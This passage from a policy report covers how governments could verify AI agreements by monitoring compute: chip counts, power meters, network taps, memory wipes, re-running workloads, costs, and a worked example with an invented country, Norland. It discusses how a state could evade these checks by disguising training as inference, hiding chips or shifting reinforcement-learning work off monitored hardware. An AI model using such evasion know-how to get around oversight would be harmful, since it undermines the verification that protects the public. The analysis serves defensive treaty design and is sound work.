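### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors met the same conflict decades ago. Measuring a warhead's radiation can confirm that it is real, but a detailed measurement would also reveal its design. Engineers responded with the information barrier, a sealed device that measures the radiation, compares it with agreed thresholds and shows only a green or a red light. It might check whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapons-grade and whether there is more than a certain amount. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and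 Britain and Norway later built one together. Inspectors have not yet used one to confirm warheads under a treaty.

The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that the green light is genuine. Every remedy described above is meant to meet the same two demands, but AI is the harder case in several ways.

Warheads hardly change, so negotiators can agree on a few measurements and use them for decades, but AI developers rewrite their programs every day. A fixed test could still establish whether a job changed any parameters or exceeded a FLOP limit. Deciding whether an experiment counts as capabilities research, however, takes judgement, and a machine that can make that judgement is much harder to inspect than a radiation detector. An information barrier for warheads can also use simple parts that both sides take apart, whereas re-running a leading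 model requires some of the most complex chips ever made.

The more answers a system reports, the more information it can leak. One light for each warhead reveals very little. A system that screened a million workloads a day and reported yes or no for each would release a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, a day. A verifier that had tampered with the device could use false answers to send out about thirty ideas a day, at 4 kilobytes each. A single verdict for each day's batch would release only 365 bits a year, but a red light would not show which workloads had failed.

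Finally, a country that already has AI chips could use a stolen training method within days, whereas copying a rival's warhead would still require plutonium and factories, even after learning how it worked.

AI has one advantage over warheads, which is that inspectors can get a definite answer about whether a file matches its hash. They can never be quite sure that a radiation reading came from a genuine warhead, because measurements vary and a clever fake might produce similar ones.

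### Whether rivals would accept narrow answers

Sceptics think the need for secrecy rules out code-level checks between rivals for the foreseeable future. Petrie and colleagues accept much of the premise, writing that existing ways of verifying AI development would require so much openness that they could harm national security and speed up the transfer of technology to competitors. The risk is worse because algorithmic ideas are so small that a government could not prove afterwards that none had leaked. A commenter on the forum version of Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests starting with coarse classification of workloads, which could give enough signal to raise a warning. The commenter argues that a first line of defence needs no more than that in the present climate of distrust.

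Cankaya and Petrie and colleagues reply that the verifier does not need to see the code. If both sides agree on the questions in advance and the operator sees every bit that leaves, the operator knows the most an honest check can reveal. Baker and colleagues likewise conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI confidentially, though many of the technologies needed are still unbuilt or untested.

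The case for yes-or-no answers is strong as long as every check passes. When one fails, the verifier will want to know why, and a yes-or-no answer cannot explain it. Failures would not be rare, since even occasional faults can make an honest operator fail an audit. Cankaya's draft calls for a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear. This would give a verifier who wanted to steal secrets a reason to dispute results, or even to cause mismatches. The two sides could agree to repeat a failed check on other hardware before anyone reads a file. This would resolve failures caused by chip faults, but not disagreements about what a program does.

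Military sites are likely to be the hardest to include. A government might accept yes-or-no answers about its commercial data centres but refuse any check on the computers its armed forces and spies use. An exemption would protect their secrets completely, but one exempt site with 10,000 chips, at the speed assumed earlier, could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, three times the EU's threshold. The verifier could still meter the power entering such a site or limit the traffic between its groups of chips, since neither requires reading the site's files.

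## Development time, installation and running costs

If two governments signed an agreement tomorrow, they could begin monitoring with inspectors and cameras. Most of the more detailed methods need equipment that still has to be designed, tested or installed.

### What inspectors could do at once

Scher and Thiergart propose that the inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that declared chips stay in their data centres. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would fill about 1,400 racks of 72 chips. Ten inspectors who divided the racks between them and spent five minutes on each would finish the count in about 12 hours.

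Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff also need little preparation, because governments have run both before. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but third parties would struggle to check their evidence.

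### Sensors and network taps

Power meters are ordinary products, but Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to develop or find tamper-proof server enclosures and sensors suitable for a treaty. The verifier also needs software that predicts how much power a declared job should use. Limits on traffic between groups of chips are closer to ready, and Scher and Thiergart think such limits need only minor changes to existing technology.

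The most detailed published costs are for network taps, in Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026.

| Where the tap sits | What passes through it | Share of the data centre's cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Prompts, answers, logins | Under 0.01% | Messages hidden in timing and packet headers |
| Storage network | Models, datasets, checkpoints | 0.3–0.5% | Splitting the light may leave too weak a signal |
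| Optical links between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% | Too much data to record in full |
| Copper links inside racks | The same, between neighbouring chips | No figure | Needs the manufacturers' help |

The first row is so cheap because much less data leaves a data centre than moves inside it. Even for a 200,000-chip site with a hundred times the traffic that Cankaya expects, the taps would need only about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Similar devices already record trading on the German stock exchange.

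Copper links are the hardest to tap because an electrical signal is harder to split than a beam of light. Cankaya expects copper taps to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. This gap in monitoring matters because manufacturers are connecting more chips with copper. Google's TPU pods can exceed 9,000 chips, so a leading training run could finish inside one pod without sending data through a tap placed between pods.

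### Re-running facilities and secure chips

A facility for re-running declared work needs chips, guards and a building, all of which governments can pay for. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets the goal of installing such a system in weeks or months, using existing parts, for less than 10 per cent and ideally less than 1 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these design requirements. Tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run are also still missing, and funding alone won't produce them.

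Secure chips would probably take longest. Engineers would have to produce thoroughly checked designs, the leading manufacturers would have to adopt them, and operators might then have to replace the chips they already own. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, today's protected areas are too limited for the largest models, whose parameters take up several terabytes. Adding a secure processor to existing chips could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG, the sealed enclosure described earlier, in less than two years and then retrofit it.

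### Comparing the timetables

| Source | Date | What it covers | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | November 2024 | Inspections | None |
| Scher and Thiergart | November 2024 | Most other mechanisms | Years of research and development |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | July 2025 | Monitoring devices plus a mutually verified data centre | A few years, with serious effort |
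| Baker and colleagues | July 2025 | Monitoring by chips and attached devices | No date, but "substantial progress" needed |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | Equipment for monitoring known data centres | One to two years |

The last estimate comes from Astral Codex Ten's summary of *AI 2040*. It is shorter than the others partly because it is newer, and probably also because the project starts with the narrower task of equipping existing data centres so that they can only run finished models.

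All these development times are counted from the start of serious work. Scher and Thiergart's two years for FlexHEG would have ended in November 2026 if engineers had begun at once, but FlexHEG is still a design. When a method becomes available therefore depends heavily on how many people are building it, and so far very few are.

### Prototypes and money in 2026

Amodo Design, an engineering company in Sheffield, is building a pilot system for verifying inference. Its head, who blogs as tomsmilton, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026) that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying international AI agreements. About 15 engineers work on this research full-time, so two years at current staffing would provide only 30 engineer-years across all methods. The company would benefit from more funding, as its head acknowledges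 in the post.

Another company, Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month test programme in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Some engineers build a monitoring system and others try to break it. The system must detect chips that move without permission and network traffic above an approved limit. It must also use power draw to estimate computation to within 10 per cent on H100 benchmarks. That target is useful for checking the instruments, but a 10 per cent error at the 100,000-chip site would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, three times the EU's threshold.

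The field is starting to attract more people. The AViD workshop on 17 May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, and its organisers offered quick research grants. The funder Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for new organisations. Amodo, Lucid Computing and the research institute RAND were hiring. A smaller workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, gathered about 40 people to plan verification for treaties, as Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

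In an August post, Amodo's head was still urging Britain's AI Security Institute to review existing pilots, award grants and set up a verification team. The post also suggests a £10 million project and test inspections at British data centres. The inspections would be modelled on the mock weapons inspections Britain ran at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990.

### The time it takes to wipe a machine

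The memory wipes mentioned earlier take up machine time, because a machine cannot do anything else during one. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the first tests, which Amodo has run.

Amodo fills the memory with calculated data, as in the method described earlier, and assumes a time limit of one millisecond for each answer. The main processor it tested could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, too few to recreate a deleted piece, which takes at least 65,536. This security requires a lot of extra calculation, and in one set-up, filling 130 gibibytes would have taken 61 hours. By dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel, Amodo cut the estimated time to 43 minutes for the working memory of one tray of Nvidia GB200 chips.

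Storage drives are much slower to fill. Amodo took an hour and 35 minutes to fill a one-terabyte drive, which averaged about 160 megabytes a second against an advertised 4,000. At that speed, filling a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take more than 24 hours. Amodo calculated this figure from a single drive and has not timed the wiping of a whole rack.

The wipe also misses some memory, because the software that performs it takes up space. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and the whole attached drive. Amodo expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped on a large system. That space is far too small for a trillion-parameter model but could hold about 50 of the 20-megabyte fine-tuning changes described earlier.

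All the memory has to be full at the same moment, or the operator could move data from one part to another. Amodo has not yet worked out how to include the memory in network switches.

A faster variant would keep the drives outside the racks, leaving only the 43-minute wipe. Done weekly, this would take up 0.4 per cent of the chips' time, compared with at least 14 per cent for a 24-hour wipe. But the racks would then have to reload their models, which could take another 28 hours under the 10-megabyte traffic limit discussed earlier. That would cancel out the time saved unless the verifier allowed a faster, guarded route for approved models. Amodo also plans to test writing to several drives at once and wiping only part of a system each time.

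### An estimate for a 100,000-chip site

Suppose the 100,000-chip site reserves 1 per cent of its compute, or 1,000 chips, for checks. Cankaya compares a 200,000-chip data centre with xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion. At the same cost per chip, the example site would cost about $4.65 billion.

The value of lost capacity is harder to estimate. According to the Carnegie Endowment, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime. At the same rate, leaving the 110-megawatt example site idle for a year would cost about $550 million, and losing 1 per cent of its capacity would cost about $5.5 million a year. These estimates are rough, because Carnegie's example uses newer chips and a delay before opening is not quite the same as lost time afterwards.

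| Item | Assumption | One-off cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge | Half of $885,000 | $0.4 million | |
| Taps on the storage network | 0.3–0.5% of the site's price | $14–23 million | |
| Taps on optical links between chips | 0.2–1.5% of the site's price | $9–70 million | |
| Power probes | $200 for each chip | $20 million | |
| Re-running | 1% of capacity | | $5.5 million |
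| Memory wipes | 43 minutes a week | | $2.3 million |
| Inspectors and guards | 50 people at $200,000 each | | $10 million |
| **Total** | | **$43–113 million** | **$18 million** |

The probe prices and staff costs are assumptions. With one probe for every 72 chips, the probes would cost only about $280,000 at the same unit price. The one-off total is 0.9 to 2.4 per cent of the site's price. This is somewhat more than the 0.1 to 1 per cent that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report from an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*. He estimates that the initial hardware for the whole agreement would cost a few billion dollars.

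Reserving one per cent of the chips for re-running is generous. It provides 2.16 million chip-hours in ninety days, while 300 of the training segments described earlier take only 8,300. Even if each re-run took ten times as much computing as the original, the reserved chips could check about 7,800 segments. If every false segment failed its check, this would give a 95 per cent chance of exposing an operator who had falsified 0.04 per cent of segments. A smaller reserve would be enough for random checks, but the extra capacity would help when the verifier investigates mismatches or screens many conversations.

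The table omits the cost of storing traffic for later checks, which depends heavily on what the tap hashes. Extending Cankaya's figures to this site gives about 150 million tokens a second. Each token leaves the site in about 250 bytes of formatting, so storing all the traffic would take more than 3 petabytes a day. Storing only the tokens, at two bytes each, would take about 26 terabytes a day.

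The cost estimate also leaves out any slowdown of permitted work, which could exceed all the other costs. If software that gives repeatable results ran about a third slower, as in LMSYS's test, the site would lose at least a quarter of its output, worth nearly $140 million a year. Recording how the original calculation ran could avoid that loss, but Cankaya has demonstrated this only on a small model.

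### The alternative of switching chips off

Governments that could not agree on detailed checks could switch the chips off. Inspectors would need little more than a power meter to confirm that a site was idle, and the operator would not have to reveal any code. But a shutdown would cost the example site about $550 million a year. Monitoring the site would cost $27 million to $41 million a year, or 5 to 7 per cent as much, with one-off costs spread over five years. With the large slowdown, monitoring would cost around a third as much as a shutdown. If it works, monitoring is therefore much cheaper on these assumptions.

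A ban on large training runs falls between the two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous AI development, while current, safe applications stay available. Many chips would keep running, so the parties would still have to track them and verify their use. According to the paper, the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could make it less effective.

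If an agreement lets chips keep running under supervision and then collapses, countries could race ahead with far more compute than they had when they signed it. The table does not include this risk. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that in *AI 2040*, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while governments hold back software progress. Kokotajlo wants governments to destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it collapses, but each side would then have to give up its newest chips just when it had stopped trusting the other. Switching existing chips off would not remove the risk either, unless they were also dismantled.

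### Moving work to unmonitored chips

Critics can also object that strict monitoring will drive work onto unmonitored hardware. A state might hide chips before an agreement begins, and a company might move to sites too small for checks to apply.

Kokotajlo replies that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments can declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. AI Futures Project estimates, as quoted in a comment on its *Plan A*, that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. The team also estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be about 36 times slower.

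This answer is reasonable for an agreement meant to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, although the team says it remains very uncertain about secret projects. It is weaker for a fixed cap on training runs, because even a small hidden stock of chips could be enough to exceed the cap. It also doesn't cover small sites that are legal but exempt, which developers might link together for a single training run.

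How much work moves to small sites will also depend on what monitoring costs. Chips scattered across small sites are harder to connect and maintain, so an operator has little commercial reason to scatter them if monitoring takes 1 or 2 per cent of its capacity, but a much stronger reason if it loses a quarter of its output.

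## From monitored workloads to a picture of national AI development

Suppose an invented country, Norland, declares a million AI chips at ten sites. Two sites have 250,000 chips each, three have 100,000 each and five have 40,000 each. As in the earlier examples, each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs at 40 per cent utilisation. A foreign verifier wants to know what Norland did with the chips over ninety days.

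The verifier has to discover how Norland actually used its chip-hours: 40 per cent went to serving customers, 20 per cent to training, 15 per cent to AI agents working for Norland's own researchers, and 15 per cent to the model's practice attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. The chips were idle for the remaining 10 per cent. Most of the training was a single run, which occupied 200,000 chips at one of the largest sites for seventy days and used about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

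### What the verifier learns at each step

Inspectors first count the million chips at the ten sites. In ninety days, these chips could supply 2.16 billion chip-hours, or about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The verifier can be nearly certain of the count, but can learn from it only what Norland could have done with the chips. Even a 40,000-chip site could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the count does not rule out a large run at any of the sites. It also excludes any chips that Norland did not declare.

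The sites' electricity bills suggest that about 90 per cent of the chips were busy. That figure might be wrong by ten points either way, because different jobs draw different amounts of power. The bills also don't show which jobs the busy chips were running.

Next, the verifier installs one faster meter at each site. At one of the largest sites, power rises and falls about once a second for seventy days, which is good evidence of a big training run if real inference is as irregular as it was in the simulations. Unless the run also used other sites, it took at most 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an upper bound that is a quarter above the true figure. The other nine meters show no steady cycle because those sites mainly run inference. The verifier misses Norland's smaller training jobs, although together they used about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for thirteen models at the EU's threshold.

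With trusted sensors on every chip, the verifier can estimate what share of the country's chips are training. A classifier that reports training 3 per cent of the time when there is none, like the one for on-chip counters, would put that share at about 22 per cent when it is really 20. It would also wrongly flag some 24,000 chips at any moment. Single alarms are therefore useless, but the national estimate changes little, and a verifier who knows the error rate can correct for it. The estimate becomes much less reliable if Norland disguises its training in a way the classifier has not encountered. The verifier also does not yet know which models the chips are running, or for whom.

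Re-running workloads can identify the models. Norland declares 98 per cent of the chip-hours, and the verifier checks 1,000 of those chip-hours at random. About 200 are training, so the verifier can estimate the training share at 20 per cent, plus or minus 2.5 points. By following checkpoints back to the start of the large run, it can replace the ceiling of 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the run's true size. Even a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have a 96 per cent chance of appearing in the sample.

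If all 1,000 checks succeed, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.3 per cent of the declaration is false. That 0.3 per cent could hide about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the undeclared 2 per cent could hide another 6 × 10²⁵. More samples would barely reduce the total, so the verifier would do better to press Norland to explain the missing hours.

Finally, reviewers read the code, logs and transcripts behind the sampled work. They can now divide the 70 per cent of Norland's computing that had looked like inference into 40 percentage points for customers, 15 for research agents and 15 for reinforcement learning. They therefore estimate that half of Norland's computing served AI development. Sampling gives this estimate a margin of about 3 points, and misjudged cases add a further error that is harder to estimate. The reviewers still cannot tell whether Norland will change its plans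 next month.

| Method | Finest place | Finest time | Content | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | One chip | Day of the visit | Number and type of chips | Buildings, sales records | Shows capacity, not use |
| Fast power meter | One site | Half a second | Whether the main job is training | Supply cable | Misses smaller jobs |
| Sensors on chips | One chip | Less than a millisecond | Training or not, or a departure from declared work | Machines, sometimes a brief look at code | Disguises, and false alarms across many chips |
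| Traffic limit | Group of chips | Under a second | Whether groups can exchange gradients | Network cables | Training methods that communicate little |
| Re-running | One logged job | One training step or reply | Exact program and result | Files, in a trusted facility | Covers only declared work |
| Code and records | One logged job | One log entry | Method, data and purpose | Permission to read, or a sealed reviewer | Exposes secrets and depends on judgement |

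### Wide coverage and fine detail

Counting and metering cover all 2.16 billion chip-hours but give only a few numbers for each site. Re-running and reading reveal nearly everything about the chip-hours they cover, but they cover only 1,000, or about one in every two million. Random sampling lets the verifier extend some of that detail to the whole country, and it works well for shares and for large runs.

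Sampling works badly for rare workloads. A project that used 21,000 chip-hours, or one in every 100,000, would have about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. That much compute would be enough to fine-tune a large model for a forbidden purpose.

A verifier can use simple measurements across all the chips to decide where to make its more demanding checks. Suppose Norland disguises a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP as customer inference. The run takes up about 0.33 per cent of the declared chip-hours, so a verifier who samples at random needs around 910 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Suppose also that sensors mark the most unusual 5 per cent of chip-hours, and that four-fifths of the secret run falls among them. The run then makes up about 5 per cent of the marked hours, and 56 checks there give the same 95 per cent chance.

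But if Norland knows how the sensors work, it may design a run that looks ordinary, and then all 56 checks will miss it. The verifier should therefore choose some of its checks at random, because Norland cannot influence where those fall.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence: features built into the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. Even if each layer missed half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape all six, provided the misses were unrelated.

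In practice, different monitoring methods would often fail together. Taps and sensors at Norland's ten declared sites would all miss an undeclared eleventh site. The verifier would then depend on supply-chain records, spies or an insider willing to talk.

### Why equal compute can produce unequal AI

Even a complete account of Norland's computing would not show how good its AI is. A neighbour could use the same 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its own largest run and get a much better model because it had better algorithms or data.

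Algorithms are improving fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, add that it fell six times faster than the cost of computing. If this is a ratio of growth rates, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The remaining factor of eight or nine must come mostly from better software and smaller models, along with changes in what companies charge.

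These are prices for using AI, and the compute needed to train a model of a given quality may fall at a different rate. But they mean that Norland's same million chips could do far more useful work after a year, while an inspector who recounted them would find no change.

Evidence from training points the same way but is harder to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case a fixed set of material from OpenAI's own codebase. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. More compute, better data and better algorithms can all lower log-perplexity, so an outsider can't attribute the whole acceleration to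 algorithms. Separating the causes would require knowing how much compute was used to train each model, which a monitoring system could supply.

Analysts sometimes correct for algorithmic progress by multiplying a country's compute by a single efficiency rate, which can mislead. As Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small runs and become more valuable as runs grow. In Davidson's made-up example, a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP improves it by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If two countries knew the same algorithms and had the same total compute, the one that concentrated its compute in a few huge runs would gain more from those algorithms.

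#### Abilities that come from elsewhere

A country can also acquire a capable model without training it. At a gigabit a second, downloading an open-weight model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes a little over two hours. Stealing a model of that size would take no longer once the thief had a fast connection out of the developer's network. Norland's records would then show its chips starting to run a new model, but no training run that produced it.

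Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers, is a partial substitute for copying that model. The developer's log would show a modest training job but not the computing that produced the original abilities, which took place in somebody else's data centre. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal.

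Compute is still informative, because a country that wants to lead cannot copy a model that doesn't exist yet. But compute is a poorer guide to how far behind a follower is. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Chinese researchers, who have far less computing power than their American rivals, "incredibly inventive" and says they could also make breakthroughs in AI testing and safety.

#### Testing the model itself

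The verifier has to test a model to find out how capable it is. Scher and Thiergart divide that task into making sure Norland presents the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and choosing tests that measure what matters. Compute monitoring can help with the first by confirming that the tested model is the one Norland trained or uses. The science of testing models was still young when they wrote in 2024, so a verifier might have the right model and still misjudge it.

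OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Unlike a FLOP cap, such limits would account for better algorithms. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the idea would help but prefer other ways to slow development. They think perplexity can be gamed because it must be possible to build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture advances made after pre-training.

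### Development that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning is largely inference because the model's attempts at tasks, called rollouts, can use much more computing than the updates that follow. The model may generate thousands of tokens on a hard task before there is anything to score. If a chip produces only rollouts, a sensor on it would correctly detect inference.

Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of growing inference depend on whether it mainly improves the answers customers receive or forms part of a more complex training programme inside the company. A meter cannot distinguish between these uses, but the workload log proposed by Dean and Larsen could, because it classes rollouts, evaluations and internal coding agents as internal inference and then divides that category by purpose.

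Agents that assist researchers are the other large part of Norland's hidden development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that in October such agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success depended heavily on the task. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software.

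The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $2,400 would rent 33 chips around the clock. The true number of chips is probably lower, because list prices include a profit margin. At 33 chips per researcher, Norland's research agents, which use the equivalent of 150,000 chips, would serve about 4,500 researchers. A verifier who counted those chips as serving customers would miss a research effort larger than many companies.

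Heavy use of agents does not prove that research is speeding up by the same amount. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to its September figures, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time, not discoveries. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, according to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026).

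There is some evidence that using AI speeds up AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is roughly right, a country could speed up its AI development considerably while the share of its chips used for training stayed the same or even fell.

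### Whether to verify inference or training first

Researchers disagree about which checks governments should build first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification would establish that the monitored chips only run permitted models, which would suit a worldwide pause on training. Training verification, which Lui considers arguably more demanding, would allow some training and check that it stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

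Supporters of starting with inference can point out that it is much simpler to prove. A permitted model's parameters stay fixed, so the verifier can approve the model once and then check that sampled replies came from it. No inspector has to decide whether a new training method is dangerous or how large a run has become. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists "only being used for inference and not training" first among its examples of claims the company wants to make provable. The most advanced cryptographic proofs, from Anthropic's FlashProve, also cover only inference.

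Speed is another reason. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers several restrictions, including wiping the chips' memory every few minutes and repeating enough output to keep hidden messages below 0.01 per cent of a channel's capacity. Its author thinks any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them unless AI greatly accelerated the search. If the restrictions took a year to install, governments would have two years to develop something better. Available equipment does not yet meet these targets, since Amodo estimates that wiping working memory alone would take 43 minutes.

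The restrictions would not have to be perfect. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the world's chips remained hidden. Once monitoring had slowed training at the known sites by a factor of 1,000, those sites would contribute about as much to secret training as the hidden chips, and slowing them further would bring little benefit.

Without tools to verify AI workloads, a pause in AI training would be far more disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification would allow the data centres to switch back on. A government may be much more willing to sign if its hospitals and businesses can keep using AI.

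Lui objects to putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but does not call it useless or urge researchers to abandon it for training verification. One good reason for caution is that a pause may have to end. Governments will then want to permit some training, perhaps of safer models, and a system that can only confirm the absence of training will not help them set limits. They would have to extend the pause or let training resume without adequate checks. *AI 2040* plans for verified training as a second stage, but that stage will need its own years of development.

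Reinforcement learning creates a more immediate difficulty. If rollouts make up nine-tenths of the computing in a run, Norland could produce them openly with a permitted model and do the remaining tenth on hidden chips. The rollouts are text, so they would pass through a traffic limit that stops gradients. They might even be real answers to customers, collected later for training. Every reply would pass a re-run because the permitted model produced it.

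Supporters can partly answer this objection, because the scheme makes reinforcement learning less efficient. It works best when the latest version of the model generates the rollouts it learns from, but the verifier would not allow the updated model back onto the monitored chips. Norland would have to keep training on an old model's rollouts, or generate new ones on hidden chips as well. Nobody has measured how much less efficient this would be for a leading model.

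A pause on training also leaves developers free to continue research. Lifland warns of a "software overhang", in which developers keep improving their algorithms but cannot use them in large runs. When the pause ends, they could apply all the improvements at once, and other countries might have stolen some of them in the meantime. Agents that design new algorithms can do much of their work with inference alone, but they would need small training experiments to test their ideas. Inference-only checks should prevent these experiments at monitored sites, but they are the easiest kind of training to run on a few chips elsewhere.

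Some advocates of a slowdown would rather not wait for either technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work beside employees in laboratories and data centres, with access to digital records and the right to question staff. They could examine both training and inference, and tell a customer's request from a researcher's. Inspections could work well within one country, but between rival countries they would expose the secrets that the more elaborate methods are meant to protect, unless governments adopted something like the total research transparency that AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*.

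The choice between verifying inference and verifying training is less stark for engineers than for negotiators, because both need an inventory of chips, network taps and a trusted place to re-run samples. If governments want a pause soon, it makes sense to start with inference verification, which is closer to working. But the parts that only training verification needs, such as taps on the fast links between chips and re-runs of very large training steps, are among the slowest to develop. These parts may not be ready when a pause ends if engineers start work on them only after it begins.
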